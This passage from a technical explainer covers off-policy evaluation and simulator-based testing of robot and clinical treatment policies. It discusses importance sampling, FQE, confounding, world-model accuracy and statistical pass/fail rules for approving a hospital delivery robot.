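Each matching action has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and each action the candidate would never take has a ratio of 0. Trips 1 to 3 match the candidate at both steps, so each has a weight of 4, and the other trips have a weight of 0. The per-trajectory estimate is 4 × (7 + 5 + 7)/8 = 9.5, which is more than any trip in the log earned. The log happens to contain three matching trips, while the expected number is two. The weighted estimate is 19/3, or about 6.3.

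FQE needs no neural network here because there are so few states. The five slow handovers have an average reward of 5 and the corridor reward is always 1, so the FQE estimate is 5 + 1 = 6. Importance sampling used three trips, while FQE also used the slow handovers in trips 5 and 7.

The doubly robust method starts from 6. The slow handovers in the three matching trips earned 1 more, 1 less and 1 more than the predicted 5, a total difference of 1. Multiplying this by the weight of 4 and dividing by the eight trips adds 0.5, for an estimate of 6.5. In practice, engineers should fit the predicted values on separate data. The marginalised weight of a slow handover is 2 instead of 4, because the robot reaches the ward by either route. The marginalised estimate is therefore 1 + 2 × 25/8 = 7.25, compared with 9 for the per-decision method.

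If a slow handover is worth 5 on average, the true answer is 6, as FQE estimates. But suppose robots that come through the lobby arrive with a crowd of visitors, and the log doesn't record crowds. Their handovers are then poor evidence about a robot that comes by the corridor, but FQE averages handovers from both routes together.

### Why long trips need enormous logs

A logged trip is much less likely to match the candidate's choices over twenty steps than over two. If the behaviour policy takes the candidate's action half the time at each step, a 20-step trip matches with a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 trips therefore has about a 1% chance of containing a match. The per-trajectory estimate is 0 if the log has no match, whatever the candidate's true return, and about 105 times the matching trip's return if it has one. Goli and colleagues call this the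 curse of horizon, because the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Logged data are more useful for evaluating a candidate policy when it is similar to the behaviour policy that produced them. If the two policies agree 95% of the time, 36% of 20-step trips match, but only about one in 28,500 trips match over 200 steps. Jiang and Li varied this similarity in their experiments by mixing the behaviour policy into the candidate. A larger share of the behaviour policy tends to make evaluation easier, but it also keeps the candidate closer to the behaviour policy, which limits how much it can change.

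A better formula can't always get around the problem. Two buildings might be identical except that in one, the robot falls if it makes exactly the candidate's twenty choices in order. Unless the log contains that sequence, the records from both buildings look the same, so no method can tell the buildings apart. Engineers need about ln(1/δ)/p trips to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing a sequence that occurs with a small probability p. In this example, a 95% chance requires over three million trips.

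This lower bound applies when the outcome depends on the whole sequence of choices. If the danger is instead a single action at the top of the stairs, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time, five logged visits to that spot have a 97% chance of including it. FQE and marginalised methods need far less data in such cases because they assume that the state captures everything relevant about the past. They can still do badly with large networks and complicated states. Goli and colleagues note that methods based on long-run density ratios have performed poorly on such tasks unless the behaviour policy was a noisy version of the candidate. Another option is to learn a model of the environment and run the candidate in it, but small errors in the model also build up over time.

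### Actions that nobody logged

Importance sampling cannot account for an action that never appears in the log, because there are no trips with that action to reweight. Suppose the candidate takes the corridor 80% of the time, which is worth 6, and a goods ramp 20% of the time, where it tips over and loses 50. Its true value is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 50 = −5.2. If the old robot never used the ramp, then even with a very large log, the ordinary estimate is 4.8, as if the ramp were worth 0, and the weighted estimate is 6, as if the candidate always took the corridor.

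The average weight gives a partial check. It should be close to 1 if the log covers everything the candidate does, but here it is near 0.8. The engineers can infer that about a fifth of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the log, but not whether that behaviour is dangerous. The check is also unreliable on long tasks, where a log may contain no matching trips and so have an average weight of 0, even when every action has some chance of appearing.

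FQE does give a value for the ramp, but that value is only the network's extrapolation. Rarely logged actions are a problem too. Ni and colleagues count an action as supported in a state only if its share of the actions recorded there exceeds a small threshold.

More trips under the same behaviour policy wouldn't help. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves this kind of impossibility for logs of several interacting agents by constructing two cases that differ only in a payoff outside the data. Both produce the same log, so nobody can work out the payoff from it. This matters if the hospital wants to change the policy of only one of two robots, because the old log may contain many trips on which both followed the same plan but none on which one departed from it.

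### From the old building to the new one

All of these methods estimate performance in the setting that produced the log. An estimate based on trips across the old floor can be badly wrong on a polished one, just as a stored value can.

The importance-sampling formula shows why. The transition probabilities cancelled because both policies acted in the same building. If they act in different buildings, each trip needs the weight

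d_new(s₀)/d_old(s₀) × Π_t [π(a_t | s_t)/β(a_t | s_t) × P_new(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)/P_old(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)],

where d is the distribution of starting states. To carry an estimate over, engineers have to know these extra ratios or assume something about them.

The easiest assumption is a shared mechanism, in which actions have the same results in both buildings and only the mix of starting situations changes. Suppose trips that start in the basement earn 4 on average and all others earn 8. In the old building, 10% of trips started in the basement, so the average return was 7.6. If 40% will start there in the new building, the expected return is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4. The engineers can calculate this without new trips, but they must know the new percentage and be right that nothing else has changed.

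If the results of actions change too, known density ratios can correct for it. Suppose tests show that the robot skids on 10% of its stops in the new building, compared with 2% in the old one. Each recorded skid then gets a factor of 5, and each normal stop a factor of 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. These factors multiply along the trip, which makes the horizon problem worse. Reweighting can't help if every stop from full speed takes two metres on the polished floor and none did on the old floor, because the logs contain no such stop.

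Engineers who don't know the ratios may still assume a limit on the change. If the probabilities of the possible results differ by at most one percentage point in total at any step, the two buildings can produce different outcomes on at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of 20-step trips. If the estimated fall rate in the old building is zero, the rate in the new one could therefore be as high as 18%. To keep the possible rate below 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.05 percentage points per step. The old log can't show whether either limit holds, because it contains no observations of the new building.

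### Causes that the log doesn't record

An estimate can be wrong even for the old building if people chose actions for reasons that the log leaves out. Suppose porters used to steer the robot by hand and could see whether the lobby was crowded, which it was half the time. Going through the lobby was worth 10 when it was empty and −10 when it was crowded. The porters chose the lobby 90% of the time when it was empty and 10% when it was crowded.

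The recorded lobby trips therefore earned 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. A policy that always takes the lobby would earn 0, because it would go through the crowds as well. Importance sampling and FQE would both estimate 8 if neither has information about crowds. A larger log would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong estimate. Every action appears in the log, so a check for missing actions wouldn't find the problem either.

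### A treatment policy for sepsis

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors in intensive care must repeatedly decide how to treat it. Testing an unproven policy on patients could kill some of them, so researchers train and evaluate policies on hospital records. For example, *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the core algorithm of a decision system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Imperial College London.

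*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a policy that recommends corticosteroid treatment according to the patient's condition. Several studies suggest that corticosteroids help patients recover from shock faster, and early ones also found fewer deaths, but later trials didn't consistently confirm this. The algorithm's reward was designed to reduce deaths, and its inputs were measurements that intensive-care units routinely collect.

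The paper gives two kinds of evidence for the policy. In the test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment matched the algorithm's recommendation. In the validation data, the policy outperformed the doctors' own decisions, according to off-policy evaluation (OPE). Published criticism of how researchers evaluate sepsis policies in general applies to both results.

Matching patients could have lower mortality simply because they were less ill. Suppose corticosteroids have no effect and the algorithm never recommends them. Of 500 moderately ill patients, 10% die, and of 500 very ill patients, 50% die. Doctors withhold corticosteroids from 90% of the moderately ill patients and 20% of the very ill ones.

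| Treatment | Moderately ill | Very ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the algorithm | 450 | 100 | 95 | 17% |
| Differed from it | 50 | 400 | 205 | 46% |

The algorithm looks as if it would save many lives, even though following it would change nothing. Researchers can adjust for severity as far as the records describe it. However, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, notes that such methods assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". For instance, a doctor's overall impression of a patient influences treatment but doesn't appear in the record.

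*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that most unbiased OPE methods depend on a known behaviour policy, which doctors can't supply. It also describes how an obviously bad policy could get a high score. Doctors almost always treat critically ill patients, so if a policy never treats them, hardly any of their records match it. The weights of those patients fall towards zero, and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate.

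In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill, and 95% of them survive with or without treatment. The other 100 are critical, and 60% of them survive with treatment. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, so the doctors' average score is 0.83. Doctors decide twice whether to treat each patient, and each time they withhold treatment from half of the moderately ill patients but only 1% of the critical ones.

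About 225 moderately ill patients in the log match a policy that never treats anyone. The expected number of critical patients who match it is 0.01, so the log almost certainly contains no such patients. Weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's value at 0.9, which is better than the doctors' value. If only 10% of critical patients survive without treatment, the policy's true value is 0.73, and 50 people would die under it who would otherwise have lived.

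The corticosteroid policy might be an improvement, but the records can't show whether it is. The paper on cardiovascular modelling cites earlier research arguing that all OPE methods are unreliable in sepsis care and that even the best may fail to tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. The review adds that results may not apply to other hospitals or to later treatment practices. It recommends treating most of these algorithms' outputs as hypotheses, keeping doctors involved and testing the tools prospectively, with safety among the measured outcomes.

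### Predicting performance from other policies

A library has one resource that the usual OPE methods don't use, which is that engineers already know how well some of its policies perform. Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *π2vec*, use these results to predict the performance of a new policy. This is the method behind LEVER's ranking step. It works as follows:

1. A pre-trained vision model turns each recorded camera image into a list of features.
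2. For each policy, FQE estimates successor features, using these image features in place of rewards.
3. Averaging them over a fixed sample of recorded states gives one vector per policy.
4. A regression on policies with known returns learns to predict return from the vector.

π2vec represents a policy as a vector that describes how the policy changes its surroundings. Two policies that act randomly get similar vectors because neither achieves anything. An older method, which lists the actions a policy would choose in a fixed set of states, makes the same two policies look very different.

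Scarpellini and colleagues consider two of their three measures of success most relevant for choosing a policy. Rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order of the policies is exactly right, 0 if unrelated to the true order and −1 if reversed. Regret is the difference in return between the best policy and the one predicted to be best, as a share of the range of returns. On a real robot that inserts gears, π2vec had a correlation of 0.62 and a regret of 0.27, while the older method had −0.55 and 0.58. On a real stacking task, both methods had a correlation of about 0.78 and a low regret. The choice of vision features mattered a great deal. In gear insertion, using the change in features between images instead of the features themselves lowered the correlation from 0.62 to −0.11. These tests involved only 12 or 18 policies per task, so the figures are quite uncertain.

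The method was worse at ranking unfamiliar policies. In one simulated assembly task, Scarpellini and colleagues trained the predictor on snapshots of three policies and tested it on snapshots of a fourth. The correlation was 0.19 ± 0.36, so the predictor may have been no better than guessing. The older method did worse, at −0.19.

There are two likely reasons. The regression learns from known policies, so it has few similar examples to draw on when a new policy's vector is unlike theirs. The vector itself may also be wrong, because FQE calculates it from recorded data that may not include the places the new policy would visit. Supporting this second reason, predictions improved when Scarpellini and colleagues used data from a trained policy instead of human demonstrations, or let each policy collect its own data.

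LEVER's merged policies can be unfamiliar in this way. Vitenko and colleagues trained each predictor only on policies available at that stage, which makes their test more realistic. They describe the result as an approximate ranking signal and don't claim that it gives exact returns. Their predictor averages over examples using decision trees, so it can hardly predict a return far below the worst one in its training data. If no policy in the library ever fell down the stairs, the predictor has no basis for scoring a merged policy low enough to reflect a fall.

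A method that ranks policies well can also estimate their returns poorly. When Scarpellini and colleagues predicted returns in the assembly task without any known results, π2vec ranked policies better than FQE, with a correlation of 0.36 against 0.13 from one camera angle. But π2vec's average error was more than eight times the range of the true returns, while FQE's was about a third of that range. A hospital needs accurate return estimates as well as the right ranking to know whether even the best policy is good enough.

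*Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) trains a model to rank policies directly. Across 12 simulated tasks, its ranking never correlated negatively with the correct one, whereas every standard OPE method it was compared with ranked policies in roughly the wrong order on at least one task.

### How well the estimators do in tests

The main early benchmark is Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE), by Fu and colleagues. It provides a log and 10 to 96 policies for each simulated task. The researchers measured each policy's true return over at least 1,000 episodes. They tested FQE, importance sampling, doubly robust and marginalised methods, and learned environment models.

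Results depended heavily on the data. The rank correlation was 0.69 on one group of tasks, where the logs included many successes and failures and the policies had learned from those same logs. It dropped to 0.25 on another group, where the logs came from varied and sometimes narrow sources and the policies had been trained separately. A reused policy is closer to the second group, and it also faces a new environment, whereas the DOPE tasks kept the same environment for the log and the test.

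No method did well on every task. FQE was among the best overall, but where it failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the worst kind of mistake for safety. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that FQE's performance depended on the data. Its correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained to stay close to the behaviour policy, but its rankings were poor for policies from a less constrained algorithm on difficult walking tasks.

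Newer methods have improved on these results. Goli and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to generate short pieces of a candidate's likely trips, then join them. On two sets of simulated benchmark tasks, they report substantially smaller errors, higher correlations and lower regret than earlier methods. For real robot grasping, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a method that predicts success from learned action values. The method's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with real success across 15 models. But those models succeeded between 17% and 91% of the time, and policies that differ so much are easier to rank than a few similar ones.

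Robot developers often use the simpler method of measuring how closely a policy predicts the actions in recorded successful trips. This can be misleading because a robot can recover from many small deviations but not from one that sends it over an edge. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) propose a score that ignores deviations of a size also found in successful trips in similar states. Larger deviations score below 1, and RACE multiplies the scores along the trip, so an early mistake reduces the credit for everything after it. They ranked 12 training snapshots per run on eight simulated tasks, using three kinds of successful trips as a reference.

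| Source of the reference trips | Rank correlation, prediction loss | Rank correlation, RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Policy runs | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Policy runs with added noise | −0.47 | 0.78 |

The ordinary loss went from fairly useful to misleading although the policies and tasks were the same, while RACE was much more stable. RACE is suited to choosing between snapshots of one training run, but it may miss a danger at the end of a trip. In a ten-step trip, a score of 0.2 at the third step lowers the total from 1 to 0.36, but the same score at the last step lowers it only to 0.92, even if that step takes the robot down the stairs.

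*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compared 67 offline measures with success rates on real robots. Only five passed its reliability checks, and only for one family of policies on one insertion task. All five essentially measured how smoothly the policy moved. None predicted how often the robot picked up an object, probably because grasps start to fail at first contact, which replaying old images doesn't reproduce.

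Whether a policy respects limits on harm may be harder to evaluate than its return. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) compared offline estimates with true performance for behavioural foundation models in a small test environment. The standard model's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with true performance for an ordinary reward, but 0.13 for a task with a constraint. Adding an explicit generative model of the states that a policy visits raised the correlation for the constrained task to 0.76, and combining that model with a new training method raised it to 0.96. The weakness therefore seems fixable, at least on a small scale, but a hospital that checked only the standard model's return estimates would have no reason to suspect it.

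## Can simulators and learned world models replace trials?

A log contains only the trips that the behaviour policy made. In a simulator, engineers can run the candidate and see what it does after its own mistakes, and a fall does no damage. Real tests are slow as well as risky. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 test runs took 100 hours of human work.

Engineers can build a simulator by hand, programming the shape, weight and friction of each object in the scene. They can also train a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what the agent will observe after each action. Many recent world models for robots are video generators that take the robot's movements as an extra input.

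### How a simulated trial works

Both kinds of test follow the same steps:

1. **Initial scene.** Engineers place the robot and the objects in the simulator, or give the world model a starting image from each of the robot's cameras.
2. **Action.** The policy receives the image and the instruction and chooses its next movements.
3. **Predicted observation.** The simulator calculates what happens and draws the new view, or the world model generates it as video.
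4. **Repetition.** The policy receives the new view and acts again, until the task ends or time runs out.
5. **Scoring.** A hand-built simulator can check where the objects are. With a generated video, a person or another model has to judge what happened.

This is a closed-loop test because the policy reacts to the predicted images. In an open-loop test, the world model receives a fixed list of actions, so the test doesn't show how the policy would respond to the predicted images.

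Simulated runs are hard to score automatically. Ma and colleagues compared automatic quality measures with human judgements of whether a simulated run had the same outcome as the real one. Measures of visual stability correlated negatively with those judgements, because a world model that generates a still image scores perfectly on stability. A vision-language model did better after special training, matching human scores on a four-point scale for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

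A hand-built simulator needs detailed information about the target setting. To build SIMPLER, a well-known example, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used photographs of the real scene, 3D models of the objects, and estimates of the objects' mass and friction (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*). They also replayed logged actions in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed its recorded path. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a can that the real one had picked up.

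A world model needs less information about each new scene than a simulator does, sometimes only the starting images, but it needs far more training data. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on about 13,000 hours of video. For the hospital, photographs of the new building might be enough to start a simulated trip, but they wouldn't show how slippery the floor is.

### The right order with the wrong success rates

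Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 test episodes to compare SIMPLER with real robots. They used several general-purpose policies that follow written instructions, including three snapshots from the training of one policy, RT-1. These are the success rates for two tasks:

| Policy | Pick up a can, real | Simulated | Open or close a drawer, real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 73.0% |
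| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 79.6% | 56.5% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 63.0% | 59.7% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | Stopped after 2 trials | 13.9% |

SIMPLER separates good policies from bad ones, but it reverses the order of the best three at picking up the can. Since those three differ by less than seven points in reality, the mistake matters little. Li and colleagues therefore propose a measure that weights each ranking error by the real difference, the mean maximum rank violation:

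MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × [1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0],

where R_i is the real success rate of policy i and N the number of policies. For the can, the largest violations are 0.067, 0.067 and 0.054 for the top three policies and 0 for the others, so the MMRV is 0.188/6, or about 0.03. Averaged over three groups of tasks, SIMPLER had an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) of 0.924. Choosing policies by how well they predicted recorded actions gave 0.375 and 0.308.

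A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict useless success rates. Suppose three hospital policies complete 90%, 80% and 70% of their trips safely, and a simulator predicts 99%, 98% and 97%. The MMRV is 0 and the correlation is 1, yet the simulator puts the best policy's failure rate at 1% when it is really 10%. The ranking is enough to choose a policy, but the hospital also has to decide whether to use any of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they meant simulation to help developers compare policies, not to replace real tests completely.

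The drawer task also shows that a success rate can miss safety risks. Operators stopped the real trials of the least trained policy after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot. The same policy succeeded 13.9% of the time in the simulator, which suggests that it was weak but not that it was dangerous. Someone would have had to measure collisions or forces separately to detect that risk.

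### How accurate are learned world models?

Google DeepMind ran the largest test against real robots in this group of studies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot. They compared eight policies on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials over the whole project. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

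Other world models more often overestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two of them with three policies on three tasks, and both made the tasks easier than they were in reality. With only five real runs per policy and task, this is weak evidence by itself. But Ma and colleagues also found that models from a public competition often overestimated success, because they generated plausible videos even when the policy acted badly.

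*ProWorld* (2026) shows how ranking and absolute accuracy can come apart. Its predictions for 12 pairs of policy and task had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with real success rates and a rank correlation of 0.94, far better than two other world models. The training data included failures. Without them, the correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.93 and 0.91, but the lines fitted to the results give quite different success rates:

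| Real success rate | Predicted, trained without failures | Predicted, trained with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

The overestimates are largest for the worst policies, which a safety test most needs to catch. A likely reason, found in *DreamTrue* (2026), is that the baseline model often generated a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, with a rank correlation of 0.937. The average bias was only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, but an error of about seven points would still be typical for any one policy. These errors were measured against a hand-built simulator, so errors against real-world results could be larger.

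The highest correlation comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 90 sessions each and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But the test was open-loop, meaning the world model received each policy's actions, apparently from the real sessions, and only had to predict their results. A hospital that hasn't run the policy in the new building doesn't have these actions.

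A world model may also predict the right success rate but the wrong kind of failure. The difference matters for safety: a robot that fails on one trip in ten might deliver late or fall down the stairs. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether world models reproduce the type of each failure and the stage at which it happens. It compared six models on two real tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, and found that the most accurate model depended on the task and on what was being measured.

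The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that video models can be high-fidelity tools for verifying policies before deployment. That seems fair for choosing between policies on familiar tasks, but overstated for deciding whether a policy is safe.

### Searching altered scenes for danger

Simulation is particularly useful for scenes that are dangerous or expensive to set up. Choromanski and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs of their scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then physically built the same scenes and ran the policies in them. For the strongest policy, the world model predicted fairly well which changes would lower the success rate most, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. The predicted success rates were again too low. The videos also showed why the policy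 failed. When asked to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

Next, they searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model kept only scenes that contained a hazard and whose danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these situations with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely again.

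This is good evidence that such a search can find real problems. But the paper gives examples and no hit rate, so it isn't clear how often the alarms were false. Measuring how many dangers the search missed would also have required real trials in scenes where the video looked safe. The hospital could take a confirmed problem seriously, but it couldn't treat a search that found nothing as proof of safety.

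SIMPLER also passed a test of this kind, though for performance, not harm. In the simulator, Octo-Base did badly when the robot arm's colours changed, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29.3% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

A rare accident may not appear in a few ordinary simulated runs. *StressDream* (2026) steers a world model towards a bad but plausible outcome that the user describes in words. In driving scenes, this produced the described event more effectively than generating many random videos and keeping the best match. The method shows that an accident is conceivable, but not how likely it is, and someone has to think of the accident first.

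### How small errors grow

Every predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors can build up during a simulated run, or rollout. A simple model is

e_{t+1} = L × e_t + ε,

where e_t is the distance between the robot's simulated and real positions after t steps, ε is the new error at each step, and L is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks. With no error at the start and ε = 1 centimetre, the total error is:

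| Growth factor L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 7 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

L can be below 1 if the policy keeps steering the robot back to the middle of the corridor, because it does so in both simulation and reality. It can be above 1 near a doorway, where the simulated robot just gets through and the real one hits the frame. If the robot has half a metre to spare at the stairs, the first two cases are harmless after 20 steps, but the third makes the prediction useless.

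Ma and colleagues measured how much video quality declined over 40 seconds. SVD started with more realistic frames than the four other models without added memory, but was the worst of them after eight seconds. Its distance from real images, where lower is better, rose from 143 in the first eight seconds to 419 in the last eight. Adding a memory of earlier frames to another model greatly reduced this distance, but it still grew from 41 to 122.

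Such figures don't show when an error changes the outcome. Ma and colleagues joined about 20 to 30 generated segments to make a complete episode. If each segment had a 2% chance of introducing a decisive error, about 40% of 25-segment episodes would contain at least one. Choromanski and colleagues used episodes of only eight seconds, while a hospital delivery could take several minutes. They name consistent videos of a minute or more as a goal for future work.

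### When the evaluator has the same gaps as the library

Even a single step can be wrong if the training data contains nothing like it. Suppose the hospital trains a world model on the logs of its old building. Training reduces the prediction error over the recorded transitions D, roughly

Σ_{(s, a, s′) in D} ‖ŝ′(s, a) − s′‖²,

where ŝ′ is the predicted next observation. A situation that isn't in D adds nothing to this sum. One network may predict that the robot stops on a polished floor and another that it slides down the stairs, and both can fit the logs equally well.

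In the old building, every recorded stop from full speed took one metre, so the world model will probably show the robot stopping half a metre before the stairs in the new building too. The stored action values also favour going straight on, but both results come from the same recordings, which contain no information about the polished floor. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the robot will stop in time, though a realistic video can make engineers more likely to believe it.

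Using the world model to choose among many merged policies makes this worse, because the chosen policy may be the one that benefits most from the model's errors. Li and colleagues mention earlier research in which navigation policies may have exploited imperfections in their training simulator.

A hand-built simulator can have the same gap if its friction values come from the old building, but engineers can change those values. The robot drives at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 1.5 metres from the stairs. By trying different values, the engineers would find that it falls if its brakes slow it by less than about 1.33 metres per second each second. They still wouldn't know the value for the new floor, but they would know what to measure. Li and colleagues varied the weight of the can and several kinds of friction in their simulator. The success rates changed by up to 15%, while the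 ranking stayed about as accurate.

### Can engineers find the gaps without a trial?

A world model can learn from more than the library's logs. Veo had already learned from a large collection of general videos, which is presumably why it could handle objects that the robot data lacked. But the benefit of such data is hard to measure. When Ma and colleagues added general and physics videos to their robot recordings, the average quality score rose from 0.57 to 0.61. The gain came from a measure of picture stability that they had found misleading, and the average of the other six measures fell slightly.

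Developers can edit a photograph of the new building to add patients or glass doors. This changes the policy's input, but the world model still predicts the results from its training data. An edited picture of a shiny floor, for example, gives the model no data on how the robot brakes there.

Engineers can also train an ensemble, several networks with different random starting weights, and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose five networks predict stopping distances between 0.9 and 2.1 metres on the new floor, after agreeing to within a few centimetres on the old one. The engineers then know that the logs aren't enough to predict the stopping distance on the new floor. But if the new floor looks like the old one, all five will probably predict one metre, so their agreement may just reflect the shared data. Assuming the worst prediction, as PROCO does, is safer than taking the average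 but doesn't help when every prediction is wrong.

Other warning signals have similar limits. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found that three measures tracked prediction error on 9,000 recorded sequences that the model hadn't seen. The sequences came from the model's training tasks, so the result is little evidence that the measures would work in a new building. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score the reliability of each piece of generated video, by comparing generated pieces with recordings of successes and failures. The network needs those recordings, so it can't learn what a fall looks like if none was recorded.

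The most direct check is to compare predictions with a few real trials and correct for the difference. ProWorld's fitted line for the model trained without failures would correct a predicted success rate of 26% to 10%. The line might not hold elsewhere, since the accuracy of the models in WorldFailBench varied between two tasks on the same type of robot. Calibrating the model in the old building therefore doesn't establish how far to trust it in the new one. According to *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), some earlier benchmarks graded the generated video, while others judged the world model using something outside its training data, such as a simulator or real trials. None tested whether the training data alone justified trusting the model's ranking of actions.

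Some of these checks already break the condition that nobody tries anything in the new setting:

| Check | What it needs from the new building | Breaks the no-interaction condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited scenes | Photographs | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | Photographs | No |
| Different friction values in a hand-built simulator | A floor plan | No |
| Further training of the world model on the new scene | Recordings of a robot working there | Yes, unless another robot has already made them |
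| Calibration against real trials | Runs of the candidate policy | Yes |
| A braking test in an empty corridor | One or more short stops | Yes, but without running the delivery policy |

Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining large numbers of simulated tests with careful, small-scale tests on real robots. For the polished floor, the braking test from 1 metre per second would be enough. A robot whose brakes are just strong enough to stop it before the stairs needs about 37 centimetres to stop in that test. If the real robot needs more than that, the engineers know that it would fall, even if the video shows otherwise.

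## Can offline tests justify deployment?

Engineers can use a braking test to determine whether one danger they already suspect is real. To approve a policy, the hospital also needs a pass/fail rule for the test results that limits how often a dangerous policy passes.

### How many safe trips are enough?

The simplest rule uses trips by the candidate policy itself. Suppose the hospital will accept only a policy that fails on fewer than 1% of its trips. A policy that fails on exactly 1% completes n independent trips without a failure with probability 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. If the engineers approve a policy only after 299 trips without a failure, a policy that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. In this sense, 299 trips without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

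Fifty trips without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 473 trips if it allows one failure during the test. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trips with no failures.

The test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails on 0.5% of trips, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

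The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and typical of the robot's work. If the engineers run all 299 trips in the same corridor on one quiet night, they learn little about how the robot performs elsewhere or during visiting hours.

### Testing a whole library

Suppose a library contains 50 policies that each fail on 1% of trips, and a policy passes the test if it completes 299 trips without a failure. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests, so each policy may have only a 0.1% chance of passing. That requires 688 trips without a failure per policy, or 34,400 for the whole library.

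It is easy to underestimate how much repeated testing can raise the error rate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) warn in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that testing two policies on the same data can double it. Thomas (2017) later corrected that paper's limit on the error over k rounds of testing from 2δ to kδ, in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

Even if a test correctly limits a bad policy's chance of passing to 5%, far more than 5% of the approved policies may be bad, because that share also depends on what was in the library. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates are bad and fail on 1% of trips, while the other five are good and fail on 0.1%. If passing requires 299 trips without a failure, about 4.7 bad policies and 3.7 good ones will pass on average, so more than half of the approved policies will be bad.

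### A lower bound from another policy's trips

If nobody has run the candidate policy, the engineers have to evaluate it from logs of other policies. High-confidence off-policy evaluation reweights the returns in such a log and uses them to compute a lower bound. The candidate's true expected return exceeds this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The candidate passes if the bound is at least the return the hospital requires.

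A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, is

J(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where X̄ is the average weighted return over n trips and b is the largest value a weighted return could take. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the hospital requires 0.7, and each trip contains a single choice on which the old policy agreed with the candidate half the time. The weights are then 0 or 2, so b = 2. With 1,000 trips and an average of 0.80, the 95% lower bound is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72, and the candidate passes.

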